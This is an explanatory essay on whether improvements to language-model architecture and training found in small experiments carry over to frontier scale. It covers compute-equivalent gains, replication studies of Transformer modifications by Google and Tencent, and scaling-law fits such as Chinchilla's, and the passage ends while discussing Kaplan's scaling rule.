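# Do AI capability improvements found in small experiments survive at frontier scale?

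## What it means for an improvement to survive scale

Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, try most ideas for improving them on small models first. A researcher trains one small model with the idea and another without it, compares the two, and hopes the difference will carry over to a model that takes thousands or millions of times more computation to train. Sometimes it does. In other cases the advantage shrinks as models grow, or becomes a disadvantage, and a few changes that looked useless in small models have mattered a great deal in large ones. A modification, here, is any change to a model's architecture or training method meant as an improvement, and the baseline is the unmodified model or method it is compared with. Frontier scale is the amount of computation used to train the strongest models of the day.

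Whether improvements survive scale affects how easily capabilities research, the work of making models more able, can be verified. A common argument is that verification is easy because researchers can train the model and read off the score. The objection is that an inexpensive test can mislead, while a reliable one requires a very expensive training run. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls advances that help only with large amounts of computation "non-trivial to verify". Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that if much progress depends on algorithms that emerge only at new scales, AI systems doing AI research would advance much more slowly without ever larger training runs. Davidson also counts a finding by the research organisation METR, that it foresees no bottlenecks, as evidence against this.

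### The basic terms

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts; a small experimental model may have a hundred million and a large one more than a trillion. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code.

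At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over held-out text, which the model never saw in training, and lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as e raised to the power of the loss.

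The optimizer, usually AdamW, is the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text to reduce the loss. Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training. The most important is probably the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high can cause divergence, in which the loss grows without limit. The best learning rate often changes as the model gets larger, so a rate that works well for a small model may work poorly for a large one.

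Users notice a model's downstream score, its accuracy on tasks such as question answering, which loss only partly predicts. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, which illustrates how much reinforcement learning can add. Researchers still compare most pretraining modifications by loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The comparison requires measuring both models' loss on the same held-out text.

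### Counting computation

Researchers count training computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a short rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, a model does roughly 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds the other 4. The rule leaves out some smaller computations. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only those.

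A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, a sizable experiment for a university group. At the other end of the range, a calculation in the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* assumes a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters, trained on 120 tokens per active parameter. That comes to 144 trillion tokens and, by the same rule, about 10^27 FLOP.

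Developers publish little about their largest runs, so any figure for the frontier is approximate. As of 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI training, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Radar Digital reports Anthropic's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, relays a clarification that this total includes the stages after pretraining. Since the statement covers only most of the models, the largest may have used more. Grok 4 took about four million times as much computation as the billion-parameter experiment.

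### Compute-equivalent gain

A drop in loss of 0.03 means little to anyone outside the field, and its significance depends on where on the curve it occurs. Researchers often convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the baseline would need to match the modified model. In Josephson's example, a gain of 2 means the modified model reaches the same loss with half the computation. Josephson also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10.

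To calculate the gain one needs a curve of loss against computation, and the usual choice is a scaling law of this form:

L = E + A C^(−a)

E is the loss that no amount of computation removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, A C^(−a), is the reducible loss, which falls as computation C grows, and the exponent a sets how fast. Suppose that the modified model follows the same law with its own constants A′ and a′, and the same E. The gain G is then the multiplier that brings the baseline, trained with G × C, down to the loss that the modified model reaches with C:

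A (G C)^(−a) = A′ C^(−a′)

Solving for G gives

G = (A / A′)^(1/a) × C^((a′ − a)/a)

If the modification lowers A without changing the exponent, the second factor equals 1 and the gain is the same at every scale, so a small experiment is enough to determine it. If the modification changes the exponent, the second factor varies with compute, so the gain grows with scale if the exponent increases and shrinks if it decreases.

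A 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter draws the same distinction on a chart of capability against computation, where an improvement either shifts the line sideways or changes its slope. Its example of a changed slope is the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, compared with the older LSTM. The Transformer's gain was 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16, so it grew about fourfold while computation grew thirtyfold. Both runs are tiny by present standards, and they don't prove that the same slope continues at larger scales.

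The exponent also decides how much a given difference in loss is worth. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, cite estimates for language models as low as 0.05. Take that value and a modification that lowers reducible loss by 2%. The gain is (1/0.98)^20, or 1.5. The quick approximation, 2% divided by 0.05, gives 40% more computation, a gain of 1.4, and this is the figure that Qiu and colleagues use. The same arithmetic run backwards shows how little loss separates a minor improvement from a major one:

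| Compute-equivalent gain | Reduction in reducible loss that produces it (a = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 10.9% |

Small errors in measuring loss therefore cause large errors in the estimated gain. If the true reduction is 2% and the measurement is off by up to one percentage point in either direction, the estimate could range from 1.2, a minor improvement, to 1.8, which would interest any laboratory.

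The exponent of 0.05 comes from a simplified law that omits E, the irreducible loss. Fits that include E tend to produce larger exponents, and at 0.15 the same 2% corresponds to only 1.14 times the computation. But 2% of the reducible loss is then a smaller percentage of the total loss, which is what researchers measure, so the larger exponent is less reassuring than it seems.

The differences between real models are small as well. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on text from the company's own codebase. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then by about 0.156 a year. At the earlier pace, an error of 0.01 would have amounted to more than five months of progress at a leading company. (Code is more predictable than ordinary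 prose, so a hundredth may be worth less on other text.)

### What can happen to a gain

As models get larger, a gain found in a small model can stay roughly constant, or it can grow. It can also shrink towards G = 1, where the modification makes no difference, or fall below 1, where the modification does harm. Finally, a modification can show no gain in small models and help only in larger ones, in which case a researcher who screens ideas in small models will have discarded it.

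Some of these outcomes are the same curve seen at different scales. A modification might have a gain of 2 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.4 at 10^22. Measurements at only those two scales would show a benefit that declines somewhat with size. But if the models with and without it both keep following their power laws, the gain reaches 1 just before 10^24 and is about 0.7 at 10^26, so using the modification at the frontier would waste nearly a third of the computation. A change in the exponent from 0.050 to 0.046 is enough to cause this. Likewise, a gain that grows because of a better exponent must have been a loss at some smaller scale, if the law holds that far down. Real curves can bend, though, and two measurements can't show whether a shrinking gain will level off before it becomes a loss.

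Josephson divides advances more simply, into compute-independent ones, which help small models and keep helping, or help more, as scale increases, and compute-dependent ones, which help only when compute is plentiful. Neither class includes gains that appear in small models and then fade with scale, which should most worry someone relying on small experiments.

Josephson's example of a late gain is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. When the method appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not a major concern. Memory became a constraint as models grew, and developers used the method in large models such as Google's PaLM. Yet Josephson puts its training gain at a factor of 1, meaning no gain. Pretraining loss does not measure memory savings, so the choice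 of measure hid the benefit at least as much as the size of the models did. The Epoch AI essay suggests a different kind of case, in which training on human feedback and training to reason would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as 2019's GPT-2 but became very important several generations later.

### Why a gain disappears

Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted in the Epoch AI essay). The quote alone doesn't show what went wrong. There are three possibilities, and each needs a different remedy.

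The gain may never have been real. A common cause is a weak baseline, as when a team spends weeks tuning the hyperparameters of its new method but runs the old one on default settings, so part of the measured difference comes from tuning. Another cause is noise. Two runs that differ only in their random seed end at slightly different losses, and this spread, the noise floor, limits what a single comparison can detect. Testing many modifications and picking the best makes the problem worse. Suppose that the measured difference between a modification and the baseline varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5% of reducible loss, and that a team tries twenty modifications that have no effect. On average, the best result of the twenty will seem to lower the loss by a little over 0.9%. With an exponent of 0.05, that is a gain of 1.2, the size that Amodei describes as frequent. If such a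 gain vanishes in a larger run, that isn't evidence that an improvement failed to scale, because the modification had no effect in the small run either.

A gain may also be real but tied to one implementation. A new way of normalising a model's internal signals may help in one codebase because it makes up for poorly chosen starting values, and do nothing in a codebase that chose them well. Gains can depend on hyperparameters too. Qiu and colleagues compared three newer optimizers, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, with AdamW on models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they used suitable rules to adjust the learning rate and related settings to model size, all three optimizers kept a gain near 1.4 at every size. With incorrect rules, the gain shrank quickly as the models grew. Someone who saw only those runs would blame the optimizers for a loss caused by the way settings were carried over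 from small models to large ones. The largest model tested was still far below frontier scale, so the study does not show whether the gain continues there.

Finally, the gain may depend on scale itself. A modification that builds in a regularity of language, such as a preference for nearby words, can help a small model that has seen too little text to learn it, but add nothing to a large model that has. Only this case is a failure of scaling, because the benefit does not carry over even though the experiment was sound, the baseline was strong, and the code was correct.

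Some causes of failure at scale take much more computation to identify than others. A second team can usually expose a weak baseline, a lucky seed or a quirk of one codebase by repeating the experiment at its original small size. Badly scaled hyperparameters are harder to identify because the damage appears only as models grow, as it does with true dependence on scale. Researchers have to retune the larger models to tell the two apart. To detect dependence on scale, they need a scale ladder, a series of training runs of increasing size with careful tuning at each step. By the 6ND rule, a step that doubles both parameters and tokens quadruples the computation.

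## Replication studies: many Transformer modifications in one codebase

Two research teams have each put many published Transformer modifications into a single codebase to see which gains hold up there. In 2021, a team based mostly at Google tested dozens of modifications on models of about 223 million parameters. In May 2026, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested newer modifications on models of 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters.

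A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer compares each token with the others and mixes in information from the relevant ones. The feedforward sublayer then processes each token separately, using a simple nonlinear function called an activation function. A residual connection adds each sublayer's input to its output, so information can also pass through unchanged, and a normalization step keeps the numbers at a steady size. Most of the modifications in the two studies change one of these parts.

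### Google's study of 2021

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) asked why engineers had adopted so few of the many proposed changes to the Transformer. They reimplemented more than 40 modifications in one codebase, Mesh TensorFlow, and compared each with the same baseline, a model in the style of Google's T5 with 12 layers that read the input and 12 that produce the output.

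Each model learned to fill in missing stretches of web text, over about 34 billion tokens. The team then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on language understanding, summarization and question answering. Separately, they trained each architecture from scratch to translate English into German. Where they could, they kept either the number of parameters or the number of operations close to the baseline's. They used the same hyperparameters for every model, except that a few variants built on two techniques called Rezero and Fixup got a different optimizer. To measure noise, they also trained every model five times for an eighth of the full length. The baseline's five short runs had a mean loss of 2.182 and a standard deviation of 0.005.

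Most of the modifications did not help. Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 finished with a lower pretraining loss than the baseline's 1.838, some by less than 0.01. Those 15 included all five gated activations, in which the feedforward sublayer computes two versions of its input and multiplies them together.

Fedus and colleagues sorted the successes into three groups:

- **Minor changes.** These included the gated activations and RMS normalization, a simpler way to keep the numbers steady. The gated activation SwiGLU lowered the loss to 1.789 and raised the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 71.7 to 76.0, with no loss of speed.
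- **Changes that add parameters or time.** The Switch Transformer reached the lowest loss of all, 1.758, with 1.1 billion parameters, though it uses only some of them on each token. A mixture of softmaxes, which combines several predictions of the next token, brought the loss down to 1.821 but ran more than a third slower.
- **Ideas born in the same codebase.** Researchers had developed the Switch Transformer and the Synthesizer, which replaces or supplements attention's comparisons with other learned patterns, in Mesh TensorFlow itself.

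The gains in the last group may be tied to one implementation, since inventors often adjust a new method to their own code without noticing. The evidence is only suggestive, because the Switch Transformer belongs to two groups and its extra parameters could explain its success in any codebase.

Mistakes in the reimplementation could also have caused the failures. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct, but most of the techniques in the study had no outside check.

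Another possible cause was the fixed hyperparameters, and the team tested this explanation on the Universal Transformer. This model applies a single block of layers repeatedly instead of stacking different ones, and its inventors had reported better results than the ordinary Transformer's. In the short runs, it reached a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. The team tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the learning-rate schedule, the width of the model and other settings. Only two improved on the original configuration. The best reached 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap, by cutting the repetitions from 16 to 2 and making the model slightly larger. Tuning therefore helped mainly by removing most of the repetition that made the method distinctive. This is only one case, and the team chose it partly because it had many settings to adjust.

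Every model in the study was about the same size as the baseline or took the same order of magnitude of compute to train, so the study tested whether gains transfer between implementations and tasks. It didn't measure how gains change as models grow. Two of the simplest modifications that did well, SwiGLU and RMS normalization, have remained in use. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* describes SwiGLU as having replaced older activations in large language models, and Tencent's 2026 baseline includes both modifications. Their adoption doesn't show how large their gains are at frontier scale.

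### Tencent's update of 2026

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested a new set of 19 modifications, most of them published since the Google study. (They count 20 methods because they include the baseline.) Their baseline resembles Meta's Llama 2. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 23 billion tokens of English text, using the same data, optimizer and learning rate for all. Computation per step stayed within 0.13% of the baseline's.

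They made two changes to the Google protocol. They judged models by average accuracy on 12 downstream tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning, where the earlier team had put more weight on pretraining loss. They also set a noise floor with full-length runs, training the baseline and two of the modifications with three random seeds each. The three baseline runs scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, which gives a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. For any other model, the test statistic is

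z = (score − 48.29) / 0.21

and the authors flag a modification as better or worse than the baseline when z is above 2 or below −2. With 19 such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 62% even if no modification has any effect. They therefore also apply the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value (the probability of a difference this large arising by chance) by the number of tests.

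Six modifications were nominally better than the baseline, by 0.45 to 0.93 points, seven were indistinguishable from it, and six were worse. After correction, two of the improvements (Softpick and HybridNorm) and five of the six losses remained. The team then trained 12 of the 19 modifications at 3 billion parameters, again on about 23 billion tokens. The table gives each one's difference from the baseline in percentage points.

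| Modification | What it does | 1.2B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes after the feedforward sublayer instead of before | +0.67 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each sublayer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | Squares the output of a simple activation | +0.49 | +0.93 |
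| Selective Attention | Learns to mask distracting tokens | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines QK-Norm with another gated activation | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines the two attention changes | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| HyperConnections | Adds a second residual stream | −2.03 | diverged |
| AttnRes | Takes a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Sharpens attention as the text gets longer | −6.21 | diverged |
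| Sigmoid Attention | Scores each token without competition from the others | −16.12 | −18.03 |

The noise-floor protocol is clearly better than comparing single runs, but it estimates the standard deviation from only three runs. That estimate is uncertain, and the corrected p-values of Zhao and colleagues treat it as exact. A t-test, which allows for the uncertainty, gives HybridNorm's single run a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction. Softpick has three runs, and Zhao and colleagues' t-test on those gives 0.0053. Correcting that value by multiplying it by 19 gives 0.10, also above the usual threshold of 0.05. By this stricter standard, no modification in the study is a certain improvement at 1.2 billion parameters. The largest declines in performance are so far outside the noise that the choice of test hardly matters.

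The noise floor may also be too low, because the three runs may not include variation from data order. Zhao and colleagues write in one place that each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, but in another that the order stayed fixed.

The baseline was retrained on Nvidia A100 chips to rule out quirks of the original hardware. It averaged 48.21%, against 48.20% on the original hardware. The match is this close partly by luck, since changing only the seed moves the average by more than 0.01 points, and one task differed by 2.9 points between the two runs. Their pretraining losses differed by 0.015, which is more than the loss advantage of Softpick (0.008) or QK-Norm (0.012) over the baseline, so loss from single runs could not have identified either as an improvement.

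### From 1.2 to 3 billion parameters

Ten of the 13 models at the larger size, including the baseline, finished training. All seven candidate improvements that finished still beat the baseline, and both earlier failures that finished still fell well short of it. The direction of all nine effects carried over, which is encouraging for anyone who screens ideas in small models.

The seven positive results are weaker evidence than they look, because all of them depend on one 3B baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven modifications would look better than they are. Their average gain more than doubled between the two sizes, from 0.50 to 1.17 points. The gains could grow with size, or the baseline could have had a seed that scored low, and only more baseline runs could show which. The baseline would have to be about 0.9 points too low to cancel even the smallest of the seven gains,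 which is more than four times the standard deviation at 1.2 billion parameters. It would have to be about 1.7 points too low, or eight times that standard deviation, to cancel all seven, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

The ranking of the seven modifications did not hold at the larger size. Softpick fell from first to sixth, while QK-Norm with GeGLU, which was within the noise at the smaller size, came first. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes, but ranks recomputed from their published scores give −0.43. With only seven modifications, a correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant, so neither figure is good evidence that the ranking reverses. At 1.2 billion parameters, the six modifications below Softpick were within 0.3 points of each other, little more than the noise, so their order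 may have been due to chance.

Softpick is the only modification that passed Tencent's correction and also finished training at 3 billion parameters, but Tencent tested a different function from the one published in *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025). The published function gives a token zero weight if its raw attention score is negative. Tencent's function, which produced its best result at 1.2 billion, gives a token zero weight if its share of attention is below average. Zuhri and colleagues found that the published function roughly matched ordinary attention at 340 million parameters, where its final training loss was 0.004 higher. At 1.8 billion, its loss was 0.12 higher and its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was 6 points lower. They used ordinary attention's hyperparameters at both sizes, so poor settings may have contributed.

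### Why HybridNorm won and then diverged

HybridNorm changes where normalization happens. Current models normalize the input to each sublayer F, and the residual connection carries the original input x past it:

Pre-norm: y = x + F(Norm(x))

The original Transformer normalized the sum instead:

Post-norm: y = Norm(x + F(x))

With pre-norm, x passes through each layer unaltered, and so does the training signal going backward, whereas post-norm rescales that signal at every layer. Post-norm tends to give the better model when training succeeds, as *GradInit* (2021) notes, but its training is less stable. Tencent tested a version that uses pre-norm for attention and post-norm for the feedforward sublayer. It won at 1.2 billion parameters, plausibly because it got some of post-norm's benefit in a model still small enough to train stably.

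At 3 billion parameters it diverged on all three seeds, at steps 2,800, 2,900 and 3,500. The learning rate had peaked at about step 2,000, and the baseline trained stably through the same period. An unlucky seed is an unlikely explanation, since all three runs failed at similar points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to a known weakness of post-norm, in which the variation in the model's internal signals grows with depth, and the larger model has 28 layers while the smaller has 24.

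The exact mechanism is less certain. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), which the Tencent team cites, analyses gradients at the start of training to explain why post-norm models need the learning rate to rise gradually. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes later work that disputes this explanation and attributes the instability to the way post-norm amplifies small changes in the weights. In Tencent's runs, the gradients stayed at the baseline's normal size until shortly before the collapse. Depth is also not the only possible cause, because the 3B model is 50% wider as well as deeper, and the team trained it at the same peak learning rate.

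The method published in *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has further protections. It normalizes the queries, keys and values inside attention and uses smaller starting values for some weights. The researchers also tested Tencent's simpler arrangement, under the name Pre-Post, and it gave about half the full method's improvement in perplexity on one of their test sets. The full method trained stably with 29 layers, one more than Tencent's 3B model, although that network had only 543 million parameters. The divergence is therefore an example of a small-scale success that failed in a larger model, but it does not show that the published method would fail at that scale.

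SSMax and HyperConnections also diverged at 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues write that all three modifications had passed the noise floor at 1.2 billion, but in their results at that size, SSMax scored 6.2 points below the baseline and HyperConnections 2.0 points below. Screening at 1.2 billion would have ruled out both, so neither is an example of a gain that disappeared with scale.

Tencent also tested both methods differently from how their inventors intended. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) presents SSMax largely as a method for long texts, but Tencent trained on sequences of only 1,024 tokens. Tencent's starting values for SSMax may also have been wrong. The appendix gives a formula that multiplies attention scores by about 8.3 at the start of training and describes this as matching the baseline's factor of 0.125, which is actually close to the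 reciprocal of 8.3. If the code follows the formula, attention began at least eight times too sharp, which could explain both the poor score and the later divergence. For HyperConnections, Tencent built a reduced version with two streams and left out part of the mixing between them, whereas *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports gains with the full method.

### How a model can lose 16 points with almost the same loss

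Sigmoid Attention ended training with a loss of 2.547, slightly above the baseline's 2.489. But its average accuracy was 32.2%, compared with 48.3% for the baseline. That is close to random guessing on these tasks, most of which are multiple choice.

Ordinary attention uses a function called softmax, which turns the scores of all available tokens into weights that sum to one. If one token scores far above the rest, it gets nearly all the weight, and the model can look up a single word from earlier in the text. Tencent's replacement gives each token the weight

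sigmoid(z + b) / n

where z is the token's score, b is an adjustable number that starts at zero, and n is the length of the sequence. A sigmoid never exceeds 1, so with 1,024 tokens no weight can exceed about 0.001. A head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) can still ignore the irrelevant tokens, but the one it wants comes through very faintly.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to this lost look-up ability. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero. Pretraining loss can hide such a failure because it averages over every token, and most tokens are predictable from nearby words. If the loss rose by 5.8 on one token in a hundred and stayed the same on the rest, the average would rise by 0.058, the increase Tencent measured.

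However, this explanation can't account for the whole 16-point drop in the average. LAMBADA is one of 12 tasks, so its collapse lowers the average by only 3.5 points. The reported losses on the other tasks are 3 to 8 points each, which would bring the total drop to 11 points at most. For the average to fall by 16 points, the other tasks must have lost nearly 14 points each on average.

Another possible cause is a mismatch in sequence length between training and testing. Every training sequence had 1,024 tokens, but many test questions are much shorter. If the code divides by the actual length of the text, a 64-token question makes the attention output 16 times stronger than in training. Test scores would then collapse, while the loss would look normal because the team measured it on full-length sequences. SSMax, the other model with a nearly normal loss and poor scores, also has the sequence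 length in its formula. Testing the trained models with n fixed at 1,024 in the formulas would show whether the mismatch caused the poor scores.

In either case, the failure is specific to this formula. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) start b at −log n instead of dividing by n. This keeps the weights small at first but lets a high-scoring token approach a weight of 1. They report that dividing by n did not perform as expected without a suitable starting value for b and another adjustment. With their own settings, sigmoid attention matched softmax at 1 billion parameters, and at 7 billion it averaged 59.6% on their tasks, compared with 59.0% for softmax. On sequences of 4,096 tokens, it needed an extra normalization step to match softmax.

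The broader warning about loss still holds despite these doubts, because Google's 2021 results include a similar case. A method called transparent attention finished with a loss 2% above the baseline's but scored 17 points lower on SuperGLUE.

### Is one recipe fair to every method?

The obvious objection to both studies is that a shared recipe favours the baseline. Engineers have spent years finding settings that suit the standard Transformer, and a modification may need different ones. The results of Zhuo and colleagues show how much this can matter. They trained 550-million-parameter models with different schemes for the starting weights and measured perplexity, where lower is better:

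| Starting weights | Pre-norm (baseline) | HybridNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme that suits the baseline | 20.29 | 20.44 |
| Scheme that suits HybridNorm | 20.44 | 20.00 |

The fair comparison is between each method's best result, 20.00 against 20.29. A replication that used the baseline's scheme for both methods would report that HybridNorm does harm, and one that used the other scheme for both would overstate its benefit.

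Fedus and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that a useful improvement should not depend heavily on hyperparameters. They also argue that if sensitivity were the problem, a few of the many methods should have happened to suit the shared settings, yet very few improved results. The first argument is reasonable as advice to engineers, who prefer changes that work without weeks of tuning. The second is weaker than it sounds, because the shared settings came from work on the baseline, rather than being chosen at random, and so favored it.

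Zhao and colleagues reply that tuning each method separately would bring back the confound they wanted to remove, since the method with the most tuning tends to win. They also observe that QK-Norm and Softpick improved under the shared recipe, which shows that some modifications can transfer without special treatment. But those two successes don't show whether the methods that failed would have worked with their own tuning. LayerScale, for instance, multiplies each sublayer's output by a factor that starts at 0.0001, so the sublayers contribute almost nothing at first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned too slowly under a recipe designed for ordinary residual connections.

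Giving every method, including the baseline, an equal tuning budget would address both concerns, but it would require many more runs. Without equal tuning, a gain under a shared recipe is stronger evidence than a loss. If a modification beats the baseline on settings chosen for the baseline, the gain is probably real, but a modification that loses may only have needed a different learning rate or starting value.

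A fixed recipe becomes more of a problem when model size changes. Tencent used the same learning rate at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, and the optimizer experiments of Qiu and colleagues, described earlier, show that a stable gain can appear to shrink when settings are transferred poorly between sizes. Researchers study better transfer rules as a field of its own, which includes *Weight Decay may matter more than µP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2026).

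Apart from tuning, the team may also not have tested the right version of a method. Its version of attention residuals, which lost more than 6 points at both sizes, differs from the one described in *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026). There, a learned vector starts at zero and sets how much each earlier layer contributes. Tencent started the vector at random values and also divided the scores by the square root of the model's width, so at 1.2 billion parameters a given change in the vector has about 45 times less effect on the scores. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version of attention residuals, so at least one developer found them worth keeping.

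### Two sizes, both far from the frontier

By the 6ND rule, Tencent's smaller runs took about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP each and the larger ones about 4 × 10^20. A gain that fades slowly with scale would barely change between the two sizes, because the larger runs used only about 2.5 times as much compute. Grok 4 used over a million times as much as the larger runs. The amount of training data also did not grow with the model, so the 3B models saw about eight tokens per parameter, compared with 19 for the smaller ones. A difference between the two sizes may therefore come from having less data per parameter.

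Replication in one codebase is good at filtering out false gains, which are a large part of the problem, before anyone spends more on them. It can also reveal instability, as it did with HybridNorm, if the team tests at least one larger model size. It is bad at finding gains that appear only at larger scale. The Tencent team left seven modifications out of its larger test, which were either within the noise or harmful at 1.2 billion parameters, so it would have missed any that help larger models. To learn whether a gain grows or fades, researchers need a scale ladder that covers a much wider range of compute.

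## Predicting large runs from small ones: scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer

A scale ladder gives losses at a few small sizes, from which researchers have to predict what will happen at a large one. They usually fit a scaling law to the small models' losses and extend it upward. They also rely on hyperparameter transfer, a set of rules for carrying settings such as the learning rate from a small model to a large one, because hardly anyone can afford to tune the largest model directly. An error in either step can hide a real improvement or make a worthless change look like one.

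### The loss formula

The scaling law given earlier treats computation as a single quantity, but a developer can spend it on a larger model or on more training text. The most widely used formula separates the two:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N, D and E mean the same as before. The second term is the penalty for the model's finite size, and the third is the penalty for its finite training text.

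Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the five constants to more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion training tokens. They searched numerically for the constants that gave the closest match between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. They measured the mismatch with the Huber loss, which gives outliers less influence than squared error does. They ran the search from many initial guesses because a search from a single one can get stuck on a poor solution.

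The fitted formula shows how to divide a budget. Because C ≈ 6ND, doubling the parameters halves the tokens, and the lowest loss comes where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of computation.

Hoffmann's team also estimated the split in two ways without the formula. First they trained each model size for four different lengths and found which size had the lowest loss at each amount of computation. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and found the best size for each. The exponent for parameters came out at 0.50 and 0.49, compared with 0.46 from the formula. To test the prediction, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using as much computation as DeepMind had used for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter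 model trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Its compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine, so in this case small experiments improved a much larger run.

Forecasting the loss itself is harder. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed part of the data, disputed the reported confidence intervals and refitted the formula. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists both sets of constants. The lower rows of the table apply the formula with each set, first at a scale within the range of the original experiments and then at Grok 4's scale.

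| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.339 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.285 | 2085.4 and 0.366 |
| Loss at 10^21 FLOP | 2.295 | 2.305 |
| Loss at 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.772 | 1.864 |
| Best parameters at 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.9 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| Best tokens at 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 94 trillion | 36 trillion |

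The two fits differ by 0.01 at the smaller scale and by 0.09 at the larger one. At the larger scale, the original forecast is below the refit's value of E, so no model could reach the forecast loss if the refit is right. The fits also recommend very different models for the same compute budget.

### How small models gave the wrong split

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published a different rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, many of them far smaller, and concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's rule increases both about 3.2 times. With a thousand times the computation, Kaplan's rule calls for roughly 155 times the parameters and Hoffmann's for 32.

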